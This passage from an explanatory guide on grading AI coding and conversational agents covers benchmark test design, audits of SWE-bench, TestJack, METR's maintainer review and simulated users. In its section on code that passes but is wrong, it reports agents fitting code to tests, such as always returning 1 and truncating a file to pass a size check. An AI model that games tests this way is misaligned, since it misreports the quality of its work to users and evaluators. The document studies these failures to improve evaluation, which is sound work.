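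To decide which tests count, the benchmark's builders compare the results on the old code with the results after the gold patch:

| On the old code | With the gold patch | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass test: checks that the agent fixed the problem |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass test: checks that existing features still work |
| Fails | Fails | None |
| Passes | Fails | None |

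In outline, grading a patch looks like this:

```python
repo = checkout(commit_before_fix)
repo.apply(agent_patch)
repo.apply(hidden_tests)
results = repo.run(fail_to_pass + pass_to_pass)   # True for each test that passes
resolved = all(results)
```

Suppose a shop's `parse_price` function crashes on the comma in "1,200". A fail-to-pass test checks that the function now returns 1200, and a pass-to-pass test checks that "12.50" still gives 12.5. An agent that deletes all punctuation passes the first test but fails the second, because the function now turns "12.50" into 1250. An agent that fails any test of either kind fails the whole task. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), in which agents make a series of changes to the same code, uses this rule to decide whether an agent has resolved each milestone.

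Existing tests can also help the agent if it can read them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a sequence of requests in one repository, and either left the tests for earlier requests in place or hid them. Visible tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. The tests helped the agents avoid regressions and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. An evaluator should therefore report which tests the agent could see.

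An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for hidden ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that evolve over several stages, agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

Terminal-Bench also runs tests, but on the final state of the container where the agent worked. If the task is to set up a web server, a test can request a page and check the response, regardless of which server program the agent installed or which files it edited. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* notes that contributors invent Terminal-Bench's tasks, whereas SWE-bench tasks come from work that people have already done. Terminal-Bench's tasks therefore have no earlier fix to take tests from, and a contributor can write the description and the tests to fit each other. But there may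 be no existing test suite to supply pass-to-pass tests, so the contributor has to think of anything the agent might break.

### Tests written to confirm one fix

Developers add tests to a pull request to confirm that their fix works and to catch later changes that break it. Tests written for that purpose can reasonably call an internal function by name. The developer and maintainers may also have agreed on details that aren't in the issue. This causes problems only when a benchmark uses the same tests to grade people or agents who know nothing about the fix.

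OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams. OpenAI calls tests like these narrow.

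Tests can also be too wide and check things the task didn't ask for. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

In its later audit, OpenAI renamed the wide category "underspecified prompts", which suggests that changing the prompt can also repair such tasks. The sympy task would become fair if someone either removed the extra tests or added the other two issues to the description.

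### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI published the first audit in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

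| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require specific implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. A strong model kept failing these tasks, and such tasks are much more likely than average to have bad tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

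Strict tests also reward models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, the model noted that Django, the web framework involved, had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had probably seen the release notes in training. A model that hadn't seen them could have designed an equally good solution and failed the tests.

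OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. Two reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

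These percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark, so the comparable figure is 16.4%, not 59.4%. Even that comparison is rough because the two audits chose their tasks differently.

"Broken" tasks include those whose tests reject correct work and those whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two reviews' totals for broken tasks are much closer, at roughly 25% and 23%. The remaining broken tasks have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. In one task with a misleading description, the agent has to format entries in a table of contents. The examples begin with one space but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the examples exactly will fail.

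Models must be passing some of the broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a model that failed the entire broken quarter could score only about 75%. Models may pass these tasks by guessing what the original developer did, remembering it, or finding it in the repository's history.

### Strict tests across a whole benchmark

OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that already looked suspicious. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common overly strict tests are across all the tasks in both benchmarks. They asked two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The judges rated each task from 1 to 4 on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject any correct fix that these developers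 might write. A task counted as overspecified if both judges gave it at least a 3.

Two of the flagged tasks come from Django:

- A form for choosing a date crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue asks for the crash to stop. The test requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0", although returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would be just as reasonable.
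- A template filter returns nothing when it should join a string to a "lazy" string, which is one that Django computes only when needed. The test requires the `+` operator to work on lazy integers, so a fix inside the filter itself fails.

Aggarwal and Hu first tried the judges on tasks that humans had already reviewed. The judges flagged 89% of 112 tasks that reviewers had found overspecified, and only 4% of 94 tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the good tasks, so requiring both judges to agree reduced false positives.

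The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because there was no set of known-good Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

On average, the top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. That alone doesn't show that the tests are unfair, since flagged tasks might just be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the gold patch, along with every patch from the top 30 that had originally passed. They also ran the experiment on tasks that neither judge had flagged:

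| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen the tests, using the judges' explanations | 61% |
| Flagged | Loosen the tests only if necessary, without the explanations | 49% |
| Not flagged | Loosen the tests only if necessary, without the explanations | 0% |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |

The model left all the unflagged tests unchanged, but it was also one of the two judges. The zero is therefore weak evidence, because it partly reflects the model's consistency with its own judgments.

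The 29% shows that loosening a good test also lets more patches pass. Most of those patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few from each, and in four of the tasks the ones they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the patches behind the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. But even much smaller gains could reorder submissions that are only a few tasks apart.

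Evaluators can start with a quick check of which tests failed. On flagged tasks, 90% of the failing patches failed only fail-to-pass tests, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. About half of the failing patches on those unflagged tasks therefore broke something that used to work. When many agents fail the same new test without breaking any old ones, an evaluator should read that test.

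### Names that the task never states

SWE-bench Pro tries to prevent failures like the pylint one by adding a list of requirements and a description of the interface to the task. The interface description gives the new names and how to call them. These additions could give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study from IBM, looked for the smallest hint that makes such a task fair.

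The hint discloses a new name only if the fix defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the fix uses it. The agent can choose any other name without affecting the result. For each disclosed name, the hint contains what a programmer could read from its declaration. For example, one task adds a way of detecting language settings to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Its hint gives the name of the new function, `get_best_parsable_locale`, the path of the new file that must contain it, and the function's two arguments, a module and an optional set of preferences.

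A fuller hint in the style of SWE-bench Pro also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. It is thirteen times as long and leaves the agent much less to work out.

The study tested three models on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests and fix shared at least one new name:

| Model | No hint | Names only | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% |
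| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

The gain for GPT 5.6 Luna is 12 tasks. Knowing the name alone didn't help it, perhaps because an agent also needs to know which file the tests import from and which arguments they pass. These numbers are noisy, though, because each model attempted each task only once. When the study added descriptions of what the functions should do, GPT 5.6 Luna's score fell back to 57.4%, and it is hard to see why more information would hurt that much. On three other Python benchmarks, the declarations made no consistent difference.

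Code sometimes fails a hidden test because the agent left out a name that the specification gave. In *FeatureArc*, agents had been told about three quarters of the names they left out that the hidden tests needed, with 44.1% in the specification for the current stage and another 30.5% in an earlier one. Before an evaluator excuses an import error, it's worth searching the task description for the name.

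### DeepSWE and tests of behavior

DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May 2026, grades each task with a hand-written program instead of inherited tests. The program checks observable behavior, not a specific implementation. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix for a model to have memorized.

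The tasks are also larger. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. But the descriptions are less than half as long, at 2,158 characters compared with 4,614. They may be shorter partly because they don't have to list internal names that no test depends on.

To compare the two benchmarks' graders, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for 900 runs per benchmark. A model judge then decided whether each patch really solved the problem:

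| Benchmark | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

In one false fail on SWE-bench Pro, the original developer had reorganized a private helper function. The agent instead put the same logic directly where the program needed it. This was a valid choice, but the agent failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the developer's version.

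VentureBeat writes that the SWE-bench Pro tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which could mean 24% of correct patches or 24% of all runs. It also reports an overall error rate of 32%, close to the sum of 24% and 8.5%. If 24% were a share of correct patches and 8.5% a share of wrong ones, the overall rate would have to lie between them. Both are therefore probably shares of all runs, unless VentureBeat mistakenly added rates with different denominators. Datacurve's summary gives 25% and 8% but doesn't make clear which meaning is right.

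Suppose a model has an official score of 50%. If the figures are shares of all runs, its true success rate is

50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%.

If they are shares of correct and wrong patches, the true rate *c* satisfies

0.76*c* + 0.085(1 − *c*) = 0.50,

which gives 61.5%. Either way the official score is far too low. Neither figure should be used to correct a real model's score, because the error rates vary with the model and the tasks.

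There are three reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Datacurve built DeepSWE and benefits if it looks better than its rival. A model, rather than human reviewers, made the judgments. And 900 runs on 30 tasks provide much less evidence than 900 separate tasks would, because one bad test can fail all 30 runs on its task. Eight badly tested tasks could therefore account for every false fail on SWE-bench Pro.

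DeepSWE is also harder, so there were probably fewer correct patches for its tests to reject. If a third of the DeepSWE runs were correct, a false-fail share of 1.1% of all runs would mean the tests rejected about 3% of correct patches. That is still very low, and the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. OpenAI's engineers and the judges used by Aggarwal and Hu also found many strict tests in SWE-bench Pro. The size of DeepSWE's advantage is much less certain. Hand-written tests can also have defects.

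### Writing tests that accept any correct solution

The pylint task shows how to turn a test of one implementation into a test of behavior. The original test file begins by importing the unmentioned function. A better test runs the tool on the example from the issue and looks at the diagram:

```python
# Depends on one developer's choice of name
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation

# Depends only on what the issue asks for
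def test_diagram_shows_declared_type():
    diagram = make_diagram("""
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
""")
    shown = type_of_attribute(diagram, "C", "a")
    assert shown in {"str", "String", "Optional[str]"}
```

The evaluator writes the helpers `make_diagram` and `type_of_attribute` to run the tool and read its output. The test accepts three ways of writing the type because the issue asks only for "something like" `a : String`. It would reject a diagram that showed no type or the wrong one.

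The same approach works for most code, and a few rules cover the common mistakes:

1. **Find the basis for every assertion.** It should follow from the task description or from behavior that users of the program already rely on. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases, which are fine, from hidden requirements, which are not. If a task asks for JSON and CSV support, the tests may use any valid JSON file, but they shouldn't require YAML.
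2. **Use the program as its users do.** Run the command, call the documented function or send the web request. Private functions and internal variables belong to whoever writes the solution.
3. **State any name the tests can't avoid.** When the task is to add a function to a library, the tests have to call it somehow. The description should then give its name, location and arguments, and leave the method to the agent.
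4. **Compare no more than the task fixes.** If the task asks for a clear error message, check that there is an error and that it mentions the bad input, and don't require exact wording. If it doesn't specify an order, sort both lists first.
5. **Remove outside influences.** *TestJack* (2026), a system that audits coding benchmarks, tells the agents that write its additional tests to avoid dependence on the network, on timing and on the particular machine.
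6. **Try the tests on several solutions.** They should fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch, but that is only a start, because narrow tests do both. They also need to pass at least one correct solution that someone wrote without seeing the gold patch. TestJack also requires each new test to fail at least one plausible wrong solution.

Someone other than the author should review the tests, since authors easily forget which details they have left out of the description. The reviewer can be a model. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of programs that run behind websites, one agent writes difficult new tests and another compares them with the description that the tested agent will see. The reviewing agent rejected 113 candidate tests, some because they required behavior that the description didn't clearly call for.

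For a benchmark with inherited tests, an evaluator can loosen the test or add the missing detail to the description. Adding the detail is safer when it is arbitrary, like the "0-0-0" in the Django task, because it gives away little of the solution. Loosening the test is better when the detail never mattered to users, but the new test can accept too much. In another pylint task, one of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepted any absolute path containing "pylint". The correct path passed, but so would `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gave no reason to use.

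## Code that passes its tests but is wrong or unusable

Coding benchmarks also make the opposite mistake of passing code that is wrong or unusable. The code may be incomplete in a part that no test covers, or the agent may have fitted it to the tests so that it works for little beyond their inputs. The code may also do what the task requires but be written in a way that the project's maintainers wouldn't accept. Incomplete and test-fitted code are false passes under any sensible criterion, but working code that maintainers would reject is a false pass only if the criterion includes acceptability, and people disagree about whether it should.

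### Incomplete code and code fitted to the tests

*TestJack* describes two patches by GPT-5.6 Sol that passed SWE-bench Pro. One was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to find the image files for each album, save their paths in a new database column, and rescan the music library. The benchmark runs a single test, which checks that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so the program can't save the paths. Some of the project's own tests fail on this patch because the column is missing, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

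The other patch was for Open Library, an online book catalog. When users' notes move from one book record to another, some may conflict with notes already there. The program should leave conflicting notes alone, move the rest, and report the number of failures. The benchmark's test contains one conflict and checks that the reported number is 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's code cancels the whole move at the first conflict and always returns 1. This isn't necessarily cheating, since the task description mentions "one failure", which a reader could take to mean that the whole move should be cancelled.

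In a DeepSWE run that is harder to excuse, the tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another. If it wasn't, the agent's code cut off the end of the file, which corrupted it. The run passed because the tests compared only the files' lengths.

### How TestJack looks for faults

TestJack, released in October 2026, audits runs that have already passed. For each one, an agent running GPT-5.5 does the following:

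1. It makes three copies of the repository: one with the patch under audit, one with the reference solution, and one with neither.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, values copied from the tests, and ordinary bugs.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.

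A second agent compares each new test with the task description and rejects any test that demands something the description doesn't. If at least one test survives, TestJack refutes the run. For a task description *P*, a reference solution *G* and a patch *s*, a test *t* refutes *s* if

*t* checks a requirement of *P*, *t*(*G*) = pass, and *t*(*s*) = fail.

Running the tests on the reference solution catches tests whose expected results are wrong. Comparison with the task description avoids rejecting patches that differ from the reference only in details the task left open.

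Implied requirements need a separate rule because it isn't always clear that an agent should have inferred them. If most models miss an implied requirement, TestJack attributes the miss to the task description and doesn't count it against the run. A real mistake can therefore go uncounted if most models make it.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
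| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted runs, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. On the other four together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of passing runs. The rates don't show which benchmark has the weakest tests, because all the SWE-bench runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the DeepSWE runs came from a mix of models. Still, the 29.2% refutation rate on SWE-bench Pro suggests a larger problem than OpenAI's engineers found. They named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks.

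TestJack's refutations on DeepSWE come to 19.9% of all runs, far above Datacurve's own estimate of 0.3% false passes, which is probably also a share of all runs. TestJack is strict, since it refutes a solution to a large task for missing one requirement. For example, one of its tests rejects code that sends "secure" cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections, because the description allows only HTTPS. But even if only one in ten refutations were right, false passes would be about 2% of all runs, several times Datacurve's figure.

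The corrected scores are rough. None of the paper's four experiments compares the refutations with human judgments. TestJack also examines only passing runs, so it can lower a score but can't credit correct runs that the official tests rejected, and SWE-bench Pro has many such runs.

### Stronger tests and changed rankings

TestJack doesn't report corrected scores for each model, but two earlier projects show how stronger tests change a leaderboard. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the gold patch and the agents' patches. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the code. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches, even though 93 developers had screened the benchmark. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those 26 tasks, 92 were wrong.

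The researchers also tested SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and found weak tests there too. One task is to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test has gaps in both the *x* and *y* values. One agent's code removes the gaps from each list separately, which passes that test but raises an error when only *x* has a gap, because the lists then have different lengths.

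Yu and colleagues also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had recorded some test names incorrectly. The new tests and this fix together changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions and left the top two agents tied.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found weak tests in 251 of the same 500 tasks, far more than the 26 discussed above. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents that had passed the existing tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

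Some of that drop may come from tests that are too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected their work by hand, they had to correct the new tests for 53 tasks because they enforced details of the gold patch. Without those tasks, the average score falls by 11.2 points instead of 14.6. Even their main example is arguable. The task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program, and the new test uses a password that isn't text. Unlike the gold patch, 25 agent patches don't convert it, but the issue as they summarize it doesn't mention such passwords.

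### Security patches that only stop the crash

Benchmarks for security repairs often check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 97.3% of the tasks in one such benchmark, SEC-bench.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, applied a stricter standard to 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. They ran the crashing input ten times, then the project's existing tests, and finally the tests the developers added with their own fix.

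| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, shows how this can happen. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the arguments as text when they weren't. A defensive patch could raise an error unless both arguments are text. That would stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but it would also break `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call that the developers' new test includes.

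The crash-check score can also rise with little improvement in the patches. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, its patches stopped 92% of the crashes, up from 72%. The share of bugs for which its patches passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a gain of two bugs out of 25.

The developers' tests are the kind SWE-bench uses as fail-to-pass tests, and they have the same weakness. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some may be too narrow or incomplete, so the one-third figure isn't an exact count of bad patches. But an incomplete fix can be dangerous, whoever writes it. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites one to PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that later let attackers run their own code. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers to ask vendors whether a score shows only that the crash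 stopped.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept agents' patches. Four active maintainers of Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

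Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted rate = share of tasks with an acceptable patch / 0.68

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

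The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published intervals leave out. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human patches, since they were already part of the project. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted rates for agents too low.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the proportion could be quite different now.

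The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the third reason concerns whether working code is acceptable. The first two describe false passes, where the code was wrong and the tests missed it, so the half of passing patches that maintainers rejected includes some that didn't work, not just badly written ones.

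### Should correct code also be mergeable?

Under a narrow definition, code is functionally correct if it behaves as the task requires and doesn't break anything else. A broad definition also requires that the maintainers would accept it.

The main advantage of the narrow definition is that other people can reproduce the verdict by running the same tests on the same patch, provided the tests are stable. A merge decision depends on who reviews the patch and when, as the 68% shows. Projects also have different standards, and a benchmark can't rank models fairly if one model gets stricter reviewers than the others.

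A merge is also an unreliable indicator of code quality, according to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of agents' merged bug fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that most of the tests merged with agents' fixes for slow code also pass on the unfixed code, so they can't show that the fixes helped.

The argument for the broad definition is that people use benchmark scores to decide how much work they can hand over. If a patch works but a maintainer has to rewrite it, the agent has saved less time than its score suggests. METR estimated how long a task can be, measured by how long it takes a person, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but the difference is large.

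It seems best to keep the narrow definition for the main score and report acceptability separately. From a single combined score, readers couldn't tell whether a patch failed because it corrupts data or because a reviewer disliked its variable names. Some standards, such as a formatting rule or a ban on new dependencies, can go into the main criterion if the task states them and a program can check them. Whether the agent took a wasteful or risky route to a working patch belongs in the partial-credit score.

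### Catching more of the wrong code

The easiest fix is to run more of the tests that already exist. The project's own tests would have caught the missing column in Navidrome. But existing tests caught few of the bad security patches, so evaluators usually need new tests too.

Basing new tests on deliberately wrong patches helps expose weak grading. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a first set of generated tests exposed weak grading in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that hadn't yet run raised the number only to 198, because running a line doesn't check whether its result is right. Adding tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251.

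Real runs are an even better source of wrong patches. On DeepSWE and the two smaller benchmarks, the SWE-ABS method, which doesn't use real runs, caught only 9.9% of the runs that TestJack's full audit refuted. Another version of TestJack, which audits a few runs per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4% of them at about 15% of the full audit's cost. But the full audit had refuted only about half of the runs that this version rejected, largely because of ambiguous task descriptions. Evaluators should therefore read a reused test before letting it change scores.

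Generated inputs make it harder for fitted code to pass. For Open Library, a test could vary the number of conflicts instead of always using one:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("n", [0, 1, 2, 7])
def test_reports_every_conflict(n):
    library = make_library(conflicting_notes=n, other_notes=3)
    result = library.move_notes()
    assert result["failed_deletes"] == n
    assert library.notes_moved() == 3
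```

The evaluator writes the helper functions. Code that always returns 1 fails whenever `n` is not 1, and code that cancels the whole move fails the last line. A program can also choose the numbers at random, as long as it records them so that anyone can repeat the test.

Differential testing runs the agent's code and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results. The evaluator doesn't have to work out each expected answer, so they can try thousands of inputs. But the two programs may differ in ways the task allows. *TestJack* cites a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined. A difference is therefore a reason to look at the patch, and should count as a failure only if the task description settles which result is right. The method also can't catch a mistake that both programs make.

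Human review can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, and it's the most direct way to measure acceptability. It's also slow. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agents' code in real projects, found that reviewers' time is becoming the bottleneck. An evaluator can instead review a random sample of the passing runs. If the benchmark score is *s* and reviewers reject a fraction *r* of the sample, the corrected score is

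*s* × (1 − *r*).

If an agent scores 60% and reviewers reject 10 of 50 sampled patches, the corrected score is 48%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Reviewers should record whether they rejected each patch for its behavior or its quality, so that the evaluator can calculate the two corrections separately. Including some merged human patches, as METR did, shows how often the reviewers reject work the project had accepted.

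## Judging conversations and answers that no program can check

A program can look up whether order A is cancelled. But checking whether the agent listed both changes first, and whether the customer then agreed to them, requires reading the conversation, because the agent and customer write in their own words. A model judge usually does this.

Conversations are also harder to compare than single answers. If one agent starts by asking for an email address and another asks which orders the customer means, the customer responds differently, and from then on the two agents face different tasks. An early mistake also affects later turns. An agent that looks up the wrong order may spend three turns sorting out the confusion, and a judge that scores each turn separately may count that mistake three times. The customer is usually a language model too, and it also makes mistakes.

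### Replaying a fixed conversation

One solution is to give every agent the same conversation. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses 109 conversations in which human writers played both the user and the agent. Each conversation is cut at every point where the agent makes a function call, which gives 506 test cases. The model receives the correct history up to that point and must produce the next call. The grader compares the call with the reference much as BFCL does, but matches text more loosely.

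In one conversation, a user asks for a flight to Naples, sees the options, and explains that they meant Naples, Florida, not Italy. Every model gets this correction at the same point. In a live conversation, a careful agent might have asked which Naples the user meant, making the correction unnecessary.

Replay shows which turn went wrong, because earlier mistakes can't carry over. For the same reason, it can't show whether an agent would recover from its own mistakes. The correct history may also help the model by giving it examples of similar calls. Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations, and Alkhouli and colleagues suspect this is why. Because the tools don't run, a model that makes a different but reasonable call never gets the result.

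When the right response is a message rather than a function call, CONFETTI checks only the type of response the model gives: asking for information, giving it, refusing, or calling a function. This check is coarse, because an agent that asks for a shipping address when it needs an order number still gets the type right.

BFCL's multi-turn tasks are a compromise, with fixed user messages but a history that contains the agent's own calls.

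### Talking to a simulated user

In ToolSandbox and the tau-bench series, a language model plays the user and replies to the agent. This tests the whole conversation, including recovery from mistakes, but the simulated user needs careful instructions. Lu and colleagues found that when they gave it only the user's goal, it invented details it had no way of knowing, and agents could draw it away from its instructions. After they added a list of what the user does and doesn't know, and then example conversations, the rate of invented details fell from 12.4% to 7.0% and the rate of failures to follow instructions from 6.2% to 0.8%, over 1,032 runs that people had checked.

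*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to coding. A simulated developer reports a bug, the agent edits the code, the harness runs the tests, and the developer responds to the result. Before any agent starts, *UserSWE* fixes the facts the developer may reveal and the developer's manner at each turn. The developer may describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may offer a correct theory about the cause, a mistaken one, or none. Fixing the facts and manner keeps the conversations comparable, though the exact wording still depends on what the agent does.

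Which agent scored higher depended on the number of turns allowed. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% of the 72 tasks within one turn, compared with 12.5% for GPT-6-Astra. After up to eight turns, GPT-6-Astra had solved 81.9% and Fable 5.1 had solved 76.4%, counting the tasks Fable 5.1 refused as failures. The final gap is only four tasks, which is weak evidence of which agent is better. But scoring only the first turn would have made GPT-6-Astra look much weaker than it was.

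A cooperative user can also make a benchmark too easy. Wu and colleagues reran 50 tasks with a developer who always described the symptom clearly and had the right idea about the cause. Three of the four agents did better, and the ranking of the four did not change. In the real development sessions Wu and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of users were that helpful for five turns in a row.

Simulated customers are probably also too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tau-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that switching simulators changed an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.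 Compared with real users in four countries, simulators made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. An evaluator should therefore use the same simulator for every agent, publish its name and version, and test with real people before predicting how customers will fare.

### How often the simulated user is wrong

Several teams have read conversations to count the simulated user's errors. An error is critical if it can stop even a correct agent from completing the task.

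| Benchmark | Conversations read | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| tau2-bench retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| tau2-bench telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
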